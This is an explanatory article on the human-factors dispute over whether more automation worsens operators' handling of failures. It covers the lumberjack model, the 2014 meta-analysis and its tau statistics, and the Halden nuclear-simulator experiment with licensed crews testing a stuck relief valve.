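# Does more automation make failures harder to handle? The dispute over nuclear control-room simulator studies

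## The predicted trade-off and the two kinds of simulation used to test it

Automation usually takes over only part of a job. It can run well for long stretches, but occasionally it stops, makes an error or meets a case its designers did not foresee, and a person has to step in. For more than forty years, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have asked whether automating more of the work makes these failures harder to handle.

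A crew in a nuclear control room may have to test the reactor's pressure relief system, whose valves open to let off steam when the pressure rises too far and then shut again. The crew opens each valve and checks that it closes. The operators can do this by hand, reading each step and working each valve, or they can use a computerized procedure system, software that displays the procedure and, at its most automated, carries out the steps while they watch. If one valve stays open, the software cannot go on, because the next step requires every valve to be shut. The operators then have to find the faulty valve and seal off its line with a second one, called a block valve.

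A crew working by hand operated that valve a minute ago and knows how far the test had got, while a crew watching the software may have to work this out, though it has had more time to look at the rest of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, gave licensed crews a task of this kind in a realistic simulator and did not find the losses that laboratory research had led them to look for.

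### Stages, levels and degrees of automation

A machine can take on more parts of a task, or it can take more authority over a part it already has. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages, modelled on how people process information: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the valve test, software at the first stage might put all the valve positions on one screen. At the second stage it would work out from them that one valve has failed. At the third it would recommend closing the block valve, and at the fourth it would do so.

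Levels describe how much authority the machine has within a stage. The idea goes back to a 1978 report by Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely operated undersea vehicles. When the task is to choose an action, a machine at a low level offers the operator several options. At a higher level it picks one and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides alone.

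Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, illustrates both ideas with a device that helps pilots avoid collisions, reducing the four stages to two for simplicity:

| | Early stage: assessing the situation | Late stage: deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **High level** | Shows only the aircraft likely to be the greatest threat | Decides on a manoeuvre, such as a climb, and sometimes executes it |
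| **Low level** | Shows all nearby aircraft | Offers possible manoeuvres, such as climbing or turning left |

The degree of automation combines stage and level. One system has a higher degree than another that is otherwise alike if it automates the same stage at a higher level, a later stage at the same level, or a later stage at a higher level. These rules only rank systems. Researchers can put manual control, a guidance display and a full autopilot in order, but they cannot say whether the step from the first to the second is as large as the step from the second to the third.

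The definition doesn't rank every pair of systems by degree of automation. One collision aid might pick out the most dangerous aircraft and leave the rest of the task to the pilot, while another shows all the traffic and suggests manoeuvres. The first has more authority at an early stage, but the second has some authority at a late one, so the definition doesn't determine which is more automated. Experimenters can avoid comparing such pairs, but designers may not always be able to.

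### What the lumberjack model predicts

The lumberjack model predicts four effects of a higher degree of automation. While the automation works, routine performance improves and the operator's workload falls. Situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is going on, declines. When the automation fails, people perform worse than they would have with less of it. The name comes from an analogy with felling trees, in which a taller tree falls harder.

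Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate inside the body. The model predicts that a more automated version will make surgeons faster and more accurate, with less effort, as long as the software works. If the software errs, the more automated version should harm their performance more.

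The simplest test of the trade-off measures routine performance (R) and failure performance (F) at both a low and a high degree of automation. The model predicts that R(high) > R(low) and that F(high) < F(low). An experiment that measures only F can test whether automation worsens failure performance, but not whether it improves routine performance. The curves between the two points may also not be straight. Failure performance might hold steady up to some degree of automation and only then drop, in which case a designer could automate up to that point without making failures harder to handle. The shape of the curve may therefore matter as much to a control-room designer as its direction.

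The model's explanation relies heavily on situation awareness. The usual definition, from the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, is noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. For a crew with a stuck relief valve, that means seeing that the valve is still open, realising that the reactor is losing steam and cooling down through it, and expecting trouble from the same valve the next time the relief system operates.

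The explanation is that an operator with less to do turns to other work and checks the automated process less often. The operator's knowledge of its state becomes outdated, which puts them at a disadvantage when the automation fails. Researchers call this being out of the loop. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) write in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that more capable automation places people outside the control loop, yet the plant still depends on them to take over when systems fail.

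Wickens lists three ways the response to a failure can break down. Operators may not notice the failure because they have stopped checking a system that has always been reliable, a habit known as complacency. They may notice it but not understand it, partly because people remember poorly what they did not do themselves and partly because many displays show little of what the automation is doing or why. Or they may have lost the manual skill that the automation replaced. Such skill fades over long use of the automation, so an afternoon's experiment can hardly reproduce the loss. Wickens also expects the response to be worst at the very first failure, when nobody expects it. This is a practical problem for experimenters, because a participant who has met one failure is likely to watch for another.

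### Control-room crews and full-scope simulators

Control-room crews divide their duties among members and routinely train to deal with automatic equipment that has failed to do its job. In *Scenario 4*, a simulator exam scenario on an unofficial study site, a tube ruptures in a steam generator, the vessel in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. One operator reports falling pressure and a radiation alarm. The supervisor selects the procedure, and the operator starts the emergency injection of water into the reactor. A second operator notices that one of the injection pumps has not started and resets its control logic, and the first operator then starts the pump by hand.

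In the United States, operators need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor's controls. Candidates must meet medical standards and pass a written examination and an operating test, and licence holders must keep passing requalification tests. The practical tasks can be quite similar to the valve example. In *JPM Sim-a*, an exam task on the same study site, the candidate lowers the control signal to shut two spray valves that regulate pressure. One stays fully open, and the candidate must notice this, switch that valve to manual and close it.

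This training relies on simulators. Their realism became a regulatory concern after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a relief valve stuck open and the operators took more than two hours to recognise it. The NRC's *Task I.A.4*, part of the action plan that followed, aimed to make simulator training highly realistic, including complex events that combine several failures and errors, and to improve operators' ability to diagnose what they see.

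Gideon and Boring (2023), in *A Graded Approach to Simulators*, distinguish two kinds of realism. Physical fidelity is how much of the plant and its equipment the simulator includes (breadth), and functional fidelity is how closely each included system behaves like the real one (depth). A full-scope simulator is high in both. In its strictest form, it replicates the control room of one particular plant, including its sights and sounds, while a computer model of the plant responds to the operators in real time. Plant owners check such simulators against events like a manual reactor shutdown, the loss of all feedwater pumps at once, or a slow loss of pressure through a stuck valve.

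The simulators in this dispute belong mostly to the Halden laboratory, a control-room research facility in Norway run by the Institute for Energy Technology. The NRC has also drawn on it, for a study of methods of predicting operator error that used real crews responding to simulated accidents. Even a crew that runs its procedures by hand at Halden works amid a good deal of automation. In one of the laboratory's plant models, Jamieson and Skraaning count five kinds of automatic device:

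- interlocks, which block actions in safety-critical situations
- controllers, which regulate power, temperature and pressure
- limitations, which keep operating values within set bounds
- protections, which do the same for safety-critical values
- programs, which switch groups of components on or off in sequence

In a full-scope study, "manual" therefore describes only the one function that the experimenters vary, whereas in a simple laboratory task it can mean that the participant does nearly everything.

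### Microworlds

Most of the evidence for the trade-off comes from simpler settings. A microworld is a computer simulation that keeps the basic structure of a job but leaves out most of the detail, so that a newcomer can learn it in hours. In one example, the robot-arm experiment that Wickens describes, participants at the University of Michigan used three camera views to steer a simulated arm past a hazard to a target. Astronauts need extensive training for the real task, and Wickens calls the Michigan version simplified but realistic. Some participants steered unaided, some followed a line on the screen that marked the correct path, and some had an autopilot that flew the path for them. They practised for several hours with automation that never erred, then completed seven experimental trials. On the seventh, the system received wrong coordinates and guided the arm into a table.

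The design's strengths are that the experimenters know exactly what each group had automated, every participant meets the same failure, and six faultless trials give participants time to become complacent. But each participant does a single job alone, without written procedures or years of experience. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite the robot-arm study as an example of a laboratory task that students can perform after a few hours of training. They add that only four of the 18 experiments in the defenders' main review used anyone other than students.

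Nuclear engineering has its own microworlds. The Rancor Microworld, developed at Idaho National Laboratory, is a simplified model of a plant. Gideon and Boring class it as a basic principles simulator, a type that gives an overview of the main plant systems with little or no further detail. According to the laboratory's *HUNTER3 User Guide* (2024), it was built so that researchers could collect data on human performance more easily than they can with full-scope training simulators. Professional crews are scarce, and the errors of most interest are rare. Gideon and Boring ask whether checking an expected error rate of one in 1,000 attempts would require 1,000 simulator runs, which they consider unrealistic.

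Experimenters have to choose between many inexperienced participants in a simplified task and a few experts in a lifelike one. Some studies fall in between, such as those that test air traffic controllers on a medium-fidelity simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning reserve the term "complex work settings" for studies that combine professional operators, high-fidelity simulators and realistic scenarios.

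### The two sides and the order of the exchange

Wickens, an engineering psychologist who helped to develop the model, defends it together with Linda Onnasch, Dietrich Manzey and Angelina Sebok. They accept that there are still few studies of real operators at work, and they consider it an open question how far the model applies to complex settings. Endsley goes further and regards accidents in aviation and elsewhere as evidence that the problem occurs outside the laboratory. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of the Institute for Energy Technology grant that the model may predict performance in simple work environments, but they dispute that the evidence justifies applying it to places like control rooms.

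The exchange began in 2014, when Wickens, Onnasch, Manzey and a fourth colleague published a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, that supported the trade-off. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* ran a special issue on the subject. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with an article by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who had doubts about the levels framework but wanted to refine it. Wickens replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), published online before the issue, that adjusting the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning suggested the field consider dropping the framework.

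Jamieson and Skraaning next published the full account of their main nuclear experiment, which they date to 2002. They had already listed some of its results in their contribution to the special issue. *Supplemental material for The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) made the experiment's scales and instruments public in July 2019, and the article appeared in print in *Human Factors* in June 2020. The same issue carried the critique by Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey and the sceptics' answer, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), in which they maintained their main conclusion. Skraaning and Jamieson then wrote *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), about which kinds of failure make a suitable test. It was accompanied by fifteen commentaries. In one, Endsley criticised the experiment published in 2020, and the two sceptics replied to that criticism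 at length.

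## The case for a general trade-off

Defenders of a general trade-off give a psychological explanation of why people should recover less well when more capable automation fails. Their main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled 18 experiments and found this pattern.

### From reliable automation to a poor recovery

The explanation starts with reliable automation, which operators check less often. Wickens sets out why in a formula for where people look:

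P(looking at a display) = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly the display catches the eye, and effort is how hard it is to move the gaze to it. Expectancy is how likely the operator thinks it is that something there will change, and value is the importance of the task the display supports. A long run without faults lowers the expectancy of a fault but leaves the other terms largely unchanged, so the operator looks less often, even at a very important display. Wickens reports that a computer model of this process accurately predicted how much poor monitoring would harm the response to failure in the robot-arm experiment.

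The operator's knowledge then goes out of date, and checking the screen again may not fully update it. In the valve test, the screen shows which valves are open now, but it may not show the steps that led there. A crew that worked the valves by hand benefits from the generation effect, the tendency of people to remember better what they did themselves.

When the failure happens, the operator may notice it late or miss it. Research on how people overlook visual changes suggests that someone who has not spotted a change within five to ten seconds will probably not spot it at all. An operator who does notice still has to work out what went wrong, starting from an outdated understanding of the plant's state, which takes time and can lead to the wrong action.

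Most of this could happen with any reliable system, however much of the job it does. The lumberjack model also depends on the effect growing with the degree of automation. Its defenders argue that when a machine does more, the operator has less reason to look at the process and fewer actions of their own to remember. An experiment can test this only if the systems it compares are equally reliable. Otherwise, the results could reflect how often each system fails rather than how much of the job it does.

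### What the 18 experiments found

Only some of the individual experiments had shown the trade-off, and Endsley and a colleague had suggested in 1995 that a medium level of automation might be the best compromise. Most of the experiments were also too small to support firm conclusions alone, so researchers pooled their results.

The meta-analysts searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onward, and asked colleagues for unpublished technical reports. An experiment qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure of performance. Wickens and colleagues later described a stricter rule, under which a study also had to measure either failure performance or situation awareness. The meta-analysts seem to have applied the looser rule, since their set includes an experiment with airline pilots that has a score only for routine performance.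 Jamieson and Skraaning call the selection criteria reasonable.

Within each experiment, the meta-analysts ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control always at 0, the least automated system at 1, and so on. They also ranked the conditions by how well participants did, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between the two sets of ranks. For performance and situation awareness, a tau of 1 means that every increase in automation went with a better result, and −1 means that every increase went with a worse one. For workload, a positive tau means that workload rose with automation. The overall figure for each outcome is the plain average of the taus from the experiments that measured it.

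| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published one-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

As the model predicts, more automation went, on average, with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer awareness and poorer performance once participants had to take over. "Return to manual control" here covers only cases in which the automation broke down completely and participants had to do its work by hand. In all but one of the experiments that measured both kinds of performance, the correlation with automation was more favourable for routine work than for the return to manual control. In the exception, a study of air traffic controllers, both correlations were zero.

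The evidence for the benefit is much firmer than the evidence for the costs. The p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count an effect only if it is in the predicted direction. One-tailed tests are defensible when a theory makes a clear prediction, but they halve the p-value. Two-tailed tests, which also allow for the possibility that automation helps people recover, give p-values of about .001 for routine performance, .06 for the return to manual control and .10 for situation awareness. Only the first is below the usual threshold of .05.

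The workload result is weaker than it looks. The published test statistic is t = −1.284 for 12 experiments, which gives a one-tailed p of about .11. The printed value of .056 is about half that, so it is probably a mistake. The individual results also vary widely. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, was unrelated to automation in four, and rose strongly with it in two. The meta-analysts asked for more research on this point.

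A different problem is that only some experiments measured situation awareness directly, by asking participants about the state of the system. In others, the meta-analysts inferred it from mistakes, such as following wrong advice or failing to act when the automation did not raise an alarm. They reasoned that someone who makes such a mistake has not realised that the automation is wrong. That is plausible, but these mistakes are also poor responses to a failure. The evidence that automation reduces awareness is therefore partly evidence that it worsens failure performance, so it can't fully support the claim that reduced awareness causes worse performance. Wickens acknowledges that the effect on awareness was weak, and that its correlation with failure performance does not establish a cause.

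### A tau worked by hand

Suppose an experiment compares manual control with a low and a high degree of automation. When the automation fails, the manual group performs better than both automated groups, which do not differ significantly from each other. The conditions rank 0, 1 and 2 by degree of automation. If a higher rank means better performance, manual control ranks 3 and the two automated conditions tie at 1.5.

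Kendall's tau compares the conditions two at a time:

- manual and low: more automation, worse performance
- manual and high: more automation, worse performance
- low and high: more automation, tied performance

No pair goes up on both rankings, and two pairs go up on one and down on the other. The numerator is therefore 0 − 2 = −2. The denominator corrects for ties. It is the square root of the number of pairs not tied on automation (3) times the number not tied on performance (2):

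τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −2 / 2.449 = −.816

Moving from the low to the high degree of automation made no detectable difference here, so this result supports the lumberjack model less strongly than it appears to. All the harm came from having automation rather than none. A steady decline, which would give a tau of −1, would mean something very different to a designer who has already decided to automate and is choosing between two versions. Because manual control counts as the bottom rank, the average tau mixes the effect of having any automation with the effect of having more of it.

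The scores also depend on sample size, because the meta-analysis treats two conditions as tied if the difference between them is not statistically significant. Suppose participants recover from 80 per cent of failures when working by hand, 60 per cent with low automation and 50 per cent with high. In a very large experiment, all three differences would be significant and tau would be −1. In a somewhat smaller one, the difference between 60 and 50 per cent might not be significant, and tau would then be −.816. In a small experiment, there might be no significant differences, and the meta-analysis would then enter a zero.

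A zero in this scheme can mean that automation had no effect, or that the experiment was too small to show one. Since small studies count as much as large ones in the average, their zeros can hide a real trend. The meta-analysts warned that they might have underestimated the effects for this reason. The ranking also leaves out the size of each difference. A significant difference of two percentage points counts as much as one of forty, so a designer cannot tell from an average of −.337 how much worse people will do.

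Jamieson and Skraaning wrote in 2018 that they had "lingering questions" about whether such rankings can support conclusions about the effects of automation, but they did not say what these were. When Wickens and colleagues defended the meta-analysis in 2020, they restated its results without discussing the ranking method. The researchers explained in the original article that they used rankings because few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so a conventional meta-analysis would have had to leave many of them out. The usual ways of estimating the missing values would also have lost the order of the conditions, which they wanted to study.

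That explains the choice of method but does not remove its limits, which also affect the sceptics' case. Jamieson and Skraaning used the same method to tabulate the few experiments with professionals, and most entries in their table are zeros. A zero means only that a predicted effect did not reach significance, so the effect may still exist.

### Where the cost begins

The meta-analysts also asked whether each increase in automation makes failures harder to handle by the same amount. They found an apparent boundary between the second stage, analysing information, and the third, choosing an action. This boundary separates software that works out which valve has failed from software that recommends closing the block valve.

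Six of the 18 experiments compared systems on either side of this boundary. Their average tau was .68 for routine performance, against .51 in the full set, and −.90 for the return to manual control, against −.34. The proposed explanation is the generation effect, in which an operator who still chooses the actions has to think about the state of the system and remembers what has been done. The meta-analysts therefore advised designers who worry about failures to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

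The figure of −.90 rests on very little data. Only two of the six experiments have a score for the return to manual control, −.816 and −1, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both. The researchers also found the boundary after seeing the results, by looking for features that the most supportive experiments shared, so it needs testing on new data.

The robot-arm experiment provides some of that evidence. It was among the 18 but not the six, and it contributed no score for the return to manual control. Its two aids, the guidance line and the autopilot, fall on opposite sides of the boundary. While the coordinates were correct, participants were faster and more accurate with the line than under manual control, and they did better still with the autopilot.

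On the last trial, the coordinates were wrong and the alarm that normally warned of nearby hazards also failed, so participants had to notice the problem themselves. The researchers counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. Wickens reports that the autopilot group did worst, while the guidance line was better than manual control and did minimal harm when it was wrong.

This fits a curve the meta-analysts had drawn to illustrate their theory, in which performance when automation fails stays flat up to a point marked "a" and then drops. In the robot-arm task, the results suggest that "a" lies somewhere between the guidance line and the autopilot.

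The curve was a hypothesis, however, and the meta-analysis could not test its shape. Ranks show which of two systems is more automated but not by how much, so a bend in the curve and a steady slope can look the same. Elsewhere the article argues that every increase in automation seems to add some risk, which is hard to reconcile with a level stretch of the curve. The article leaves open how closely the relationship follows a straight line.

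The point "a" also makes the model harder to refute. An experiment that finds no loss of failure performance may have tested only systems below "a". Jamieson and Skraaning themselves considered this explanation for an earlier nuclear experiment, in which automated procedures sped up routine work and had no effect on failure performance. If researchers can place "a" wherever the results require, no such finding can count against the model. Fixing "a" in advance at the boundary between analysis and action would solve this problem, because the model would then predict a loss for any system that chooses or carries out actions.

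The meta-analysts also examined participants' expertise, the number of tasks they did at once and the quality of the displays. None of these appeared to change the trade-off, though there were too few experiments to rule out an influence. They could not examine training for failures, because none of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with automation that failed. This gap is larger for nuclear plants than for most of the settings in the review, because control-room crews get a good deal of practice with equipment that fails.

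### Later tests

If lost awareness causes poor recovery, restoring awareness should improve recovery. Wickens describes a test of this by Fitri Trapsilawati in Singapore, involving 48 participants with air traffic control experience. An automated aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of correct advice, it recommended one that would put two aircraft in conflict. Ordinary radar shows traffic from above, which makes such a mistake hard to see when aircraft are climbing or descending. Half the participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side.

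Participants without the extra display resolved noticeably fewer conflicts when the aid first failed. With the display, the drop was much smaller, and participants also answered questions about the traffic more accurately. This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations in the meta-analysis, because the experimenters changed the information available to participants and measured how well they recovered. But the display improved awareness more while the aid was reliable than when it made mistakes, so the gain in awareness does not closely match the improvement in recovery. The experiment also did not include a failure at a low degree of automation. Wickens says the full experiment, which would vary both the display and the degree of automation, has yet to be done.

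Newer meta-analyses test parts of the explanation. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combines 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and finds a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This supports the last step, from poor awareness to poor performance, but does not establish that more automation reduces awareness. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, address the earlier steps by examining how partly automated driving affects drivers' workload, where they look and whether they take up other activities. They describe previous findings as mixed. They study what drivers do while the automation is running, not how well they recover when it fails.

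In 2025, a research group in Western Australia published a more direct test of the trade-off, an experiment with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. One aid, with a lower degree of automation, highlighted pairs of aircraft that were in conflict or would pass close to each other, but left participants to resolve the conflicts. The other, with a higher degree, resolved the conflicts itself. Some participants had one aid and some had both. The automation failed only once.

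The lumberjack model predicted that participants would cope better when the highlighting failed than when the automatic resolution did, but they coped worse. Among participants who had only one aid, the share who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the highlighting than with the automatic resolution. The researchers suggest that participants had come to rely on the highlighting to show them where to look, so they were unlikely to check unmarked aircraft.

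When only the automatic resolution failed, participants who had both highlighting and automatic resolution noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those with automatic resolution alone, and fewer of them missed the failure. When both aids failed together, the share who missed it was 15 percentage points higher than among participants with automatic resolution alone. These results support the idea that failures do harm when people have stopped looking in the right place. They also count against predicting that harm from the degree of automation alone, since a modest aid that directs attention can leave people worse prepared than a more powerful one that acts for them.

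## The main nuclear experiment and its results

In 2002, twelve years before the meta-analysis appeared, the Halden laboratory ran an experiment that, unlike those described so far, tested nuclear operators. Jamieson and Skraaning later used it as their main evidence against the lumberjack model. Licensed crews tested a pressure relief system under four degrees of automation and found a valve stuck open. They then had to deal with the same valve twice more as problems developed in the plant.

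### An old experiment, analysed again

In their 2018 slides, Jamieson and Skraaning list the study as the second of two experiments on automating procedures. They name Ann Britt Skjerve, Maren Helene Rø Eitrheim and Gisle Andresen as the principal investigators of the older studies they drew on. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves reran the statistics, checked the earlier findings, looked for new ones and related them to later research.

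The experiment was not designed to test the lumberjack model. Researchers already knew of the out-of-the-loop problem in 2002, and the original team asked operators about it, but the meta-analysis that set out the trade-off in detail came later. According to the published article's abstract, its measures were selected from the model, but Jamieson and Skraaning could only have chosen from what the laboratory had recorded many years before.

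Because of this history, nobody could have arranged the scenarios or the scoring to make the model look wrong. But the experiment lacks a measure of routine performance, which a purpose-built test would have included, so it tests only one side of the trade-off.

### The crews and the four conditions

Eight crews of three licensed operators each took part. Every crew worked under all four degrees of automation, for a total of 32 runs. Comparing each crew with itself removes the effect of general differences in skill between crews, which is important with only eight crews.

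The crews worked in HAMBO, the laboratory's simulator of a boiling-water reactor. In this type of reactor, water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine.

The procedure software was called COPMA. In the manual condition, the operators carried out the procedure themselves. In the other three, the software took over more and more of the work. When it ran the valve test, it sent the signal that should make the valves close again, checked whether the plant met the conditions for the next step, and went on only if it did.

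Jamieson and Skraaning ranked the four conditions by two yardsticks. One was the four stages of a task. The other was an industry standard for computerized procedures, IEEE 1786, in its 2011 edition. Since the standard is nine years younger than the experiment, this ranking also came after the event. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, set out the three types of system that the standard recognises:

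- Type 1 puts the text of the procedure on a screen, perhaps with links and a marker that keeps the operator's place.
- Type 2 also reads live data from the plant and works out whether the conditions of a step hold, but it cannot send commands.
- Type 3 includes controls that can send commands from within the procedure.

These types do not correspond one to one to the four conditions, but they show how more automation can change a crew's work. With a Type 1 system, the operators still look up each valve position and judge whether to continue. A Type 2 system looks up the positions and indicates whether to continue, and a Type 3 system can also move the valve.

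The most automated version of the valve test sends signals to valves, so it crosses the boundary from analysis to action, where the meta-analysts suggested that losses begin. The model's defenders therefore can't explain the absence of a loss by saying that this version used too little automation.

The comparison still differs from the usual laboratory one. A participant who works by hand in a microworld often decides what to do next, while a control-room crew working by hand follows a written procedure whose writers chose most of the actions years earlier. Automating that procedure means the crew no longer carries out the steps or checks between them, but it takes away fewer decisions. Crews working by hand may therefore get less of the memory advantage that comes from choosing one's own actions.

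Fernandes and colleagues, however, warn against treating procedure use as a simple pre-programmed task. They cite an earlier Halden study of complex emergencies in which crews sometimes deliberately departed from the current procedure step, and 67 per cent of these departures had good consequences. Crews therefore keep some choices, and they may need them most when a procedure no longer fits the situation.

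### What happened in a run

Each run began with a periodic test of the pressure relief system, which took about 30 minutes. The crew or the software opened and closed 16 pilot valves, small valves that each control a much larger relief valve. Each relief valve was supposed to open and then shut in response. The test ended with a check that every relief valve had closed.

One valve was stuck open because its pilot valve had failed. This failure also stopped the software in the automated conditions. The experimenters wanted this phase to give the crew a chance to notice the fault and close the block valve on the same line.

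A relief valve that sticks open keeps releasing steam from the reactor after it has relieved the excess pressure. The pressure keeps falling, which lowers the boiling point of the water, so the reactor cools quickly. This rapid cooling strains thick steel parts. The escaping steam also leaves less cooling water to cover the fuel. Operators cannot shut the stuck valve, but they can stop the flow by closing the block valve, which leaves the other relief valves free to work. The operators at Three Mile Island eventually stopped their leak by closing a block valve.

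In the second phase, something went wrong elsewhere in the plant, and the relief system came into use for real. The laboratory had prepared four variants of the scenario, each with a different faulty relief valve and a different disturbance:

| Variant | Disturbance in the second phase |
|---|---|
| 1 | An electrical failure closes the turbine bypass valve |
| 2 | A leak leads to isolation of the steam lines |
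| 3 | A leak occurs in the turbine hall |
| 4 | A pump that cools the condenser stops |

The first disturbance closes a route that lets steam bypass the turbine and reach the condenser, where it turns back into water. Isolating the steam lines traps steam on the reactor's side, and a condenser without cooling can't keep taking steam. In all four variants, the relief system helped keep the plant safe, but one of its valves would not shut. The crew had to close the block valve quickly while also dealing with the disturbance that had triggered the relief system.

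The third phase began with an automatic reactor trip, a rapid shutdown started by the plant's own protection system. The trip again set off the relief system and exposed the stuck valve. The crew was again expected to close the block valve as soon as possible, but now also had to manage the shutdown and whatever remained of the earlier disturbance.

A crew that understood the first fault therefore had an advantage in the next two phases, so the scenario is a reasonable test for an out-of-the-loop problem.

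### Repetition and the mixing of variants

Each crew faced a stuck relief valve in all four of its runs, so only its first run could have tested how it responded to this kind of fault for the first time in the experiment. That is eight of the 32 runs, or two per condition on average. Wickens expects automation to do the most harm at the very first failure, and Endsley argues that another failure would hardly have surprised the crews after the first run.

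The two researchers answer that the crews did not simply learn the block-valve solution. Some discovered it, some tried less productive approaches, and some never solved the scenario. Crews also differed in when they first used the solution, whether they used it again in later variants, and how long they took. If everyone had learned the solution in the first run, nearly all the later scores would have been high, and the experiment could not have distinguished between the conditions. The spread of results shows that the task stayed difficult, but not that the crews were still unprepared for a fault, which the model's prediction about first failures requires.

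The laboratory assigned the four variants to the four conditions at random, which protects against systematic bias, such as always pairing the hardest variant with the most automation. With 32 runs and 16 possible pairings of variant and condition, each pairing would occur twice on average, though chance could make the numbers uneven. A balanced plan, known as a Latin square, would have fixed the numbers in advance. The researchers concede that a more elaborate plan like this would have been good practice, but point out that random ordering satisfies the assumptions of their analysis and that the alternatives have drawbacks too.

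Even with random assignment, if one variant was harder than another, crews' times and scores varied for a reason unrelated to automation, which makes a real effect of automation harder to detect. Jamieson and Skraaning raised this possible criticism themselves in 2018. They answered that other experiments at the laboratory had used very similar methods and had found the effects their designers expected. Those results show that the general approach can detect some effects in a noisy setting, but not how large an effect this experiment could have missed, which depends on its statistical power.

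### What the laboratory measured

Response time and task performance measured how well the crews handled the failure. Task performance was a score from the Operator Performance Assessment System (OPAS), a Halden method in which plant experts list beforehand what a good crew should do in a scenario and then score the crew against that list. A crew might close the block valve late but still get a good task performance score by handling the rest of the disturbance well.

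Workload was measured subjectively, by how demanding the operators found the work. Every run included a fault, a disturbance and a reactor trip, so a failure to find lower workload is weaker evidence against the lumberjack model than it would be in an uneventful session.

The laboratory measured situation awareness with the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), which operators filled in at the end of each scenario. It listed eight process parameters, which are quantities such as pressures and temperatures that describe the state of a plant. Operators rated how important each had been to the way the scenario developed, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). Experts had assessed the parameters in advance, and the researchers scored each of an operator's answers as agreeing or disagreeing with the experts' assessment.

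An operator who agreed with the experts on six parameters would thus score higher than one who agreed on four. A high score means that the operator's view of what mattered resembled the experts'. The questionnaire did not ask what any pressure or temperature had been at a given moment. One of the main points in dispute is whether agreement with the experts amounts to situation awareness.

The operators also rated how well they and the automation had worked together. A second rating covered out-of-the-loop performance, the difficulties that people tend to have when automation has been doing the work. A higher score on this scale meant that the operator had less difficulty carrying out the procedure.

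### What they found

More automation did not measurably slow the crews' response to the failure, worsen their handling of it, or change their workload. Their situation awareness scores rose, although the model predicts a fall. But the operators gave the higher degrees of automation worse ratings.

| Measure | Lumberjack prediction for more automation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower when automation fails | No significant effect |
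| Task performance (OPAS) | Worse when automation fails | No significant effect |
| Workload | Lower while automation works | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness (IPAQ) | Lower | Higher: F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05 |
| Cooperation with automation | Not part of the model | Rated worse: F(3,63) = 14.69 |
| Out-of-the-loop performance | Disputed | Rated worse: F(3,63) = 5.12 |

F is the ratio of the variation between the conditions to the variation that the conditions do not explain, so a larger F is stronger evidence that the conditions differ. By this standard, the operators' complaints are the experiment's clearest results. The rise in awareness, which attracted far more attention, is the weakest of the three significant or nearly significant findings.

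The two performance results give no evidence of a loss, but they do not show that performance was the same at every degree of automation. In *The Harder They Fall?*, the sceptics added comparable data from two more test scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). Both p-values are far above the usual threshold of .05, so the first analysis had not just narrowly missed a significant loss. The strength of this evidence still depends on how small a loss the larger data set could have revealed.

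The results are also hard to reconcile with each other. If the operators really understood the plant better with more automation, they might have been expected to deal with the stuck valve better, but they didn't. Their greater understanding may not have been the kind needed to close a block valve quickly, or the performance measures may have been too variable to show a benefit. Automation may also have improved their understanding but handicapped them in a separate way, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. The experiment can't show which explanation is right. It found no sign of the chain the defenders describe, in which lower awareness leads to a poorer response.

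In their ratings, the operators reported feeling less comfortable with the more automated procedures, even though their measured performance did not suffer. The researchers suggest that the operators may have found the software unfamiliar, already disliked automation, or given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. They also point out that the model makes no predictions about how people perceive automation. The defenders reply that the out-of-the-loop questions bear directly on the model's main assumptions and deserved more weight.

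Operators at working plants have reported similar difficulties. Fernandes and colleagues describe research on an automated procedure that Nordic plants use to start and shut down their turbines. It typically has 50 to 70 small steps, grouped into about six sequences with conditions attached. Nineteen people from five control rooms in two countries took part in interviews and tests. Among other things, the operators had trouble understanding what to do if the automatic sequence stopped partway, and the system sometimes surprised them when they switched from manual to automatic operation.

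The Halden crews faced much the same situation when the valve test stopped at a fault. The Nordic research makes it less likely that their complaints were only a reaction to an unfamiliar laboratory system. But that research, too, is a record of operators' opinions, so it cannot show that such a system slows anyone down when something fails.

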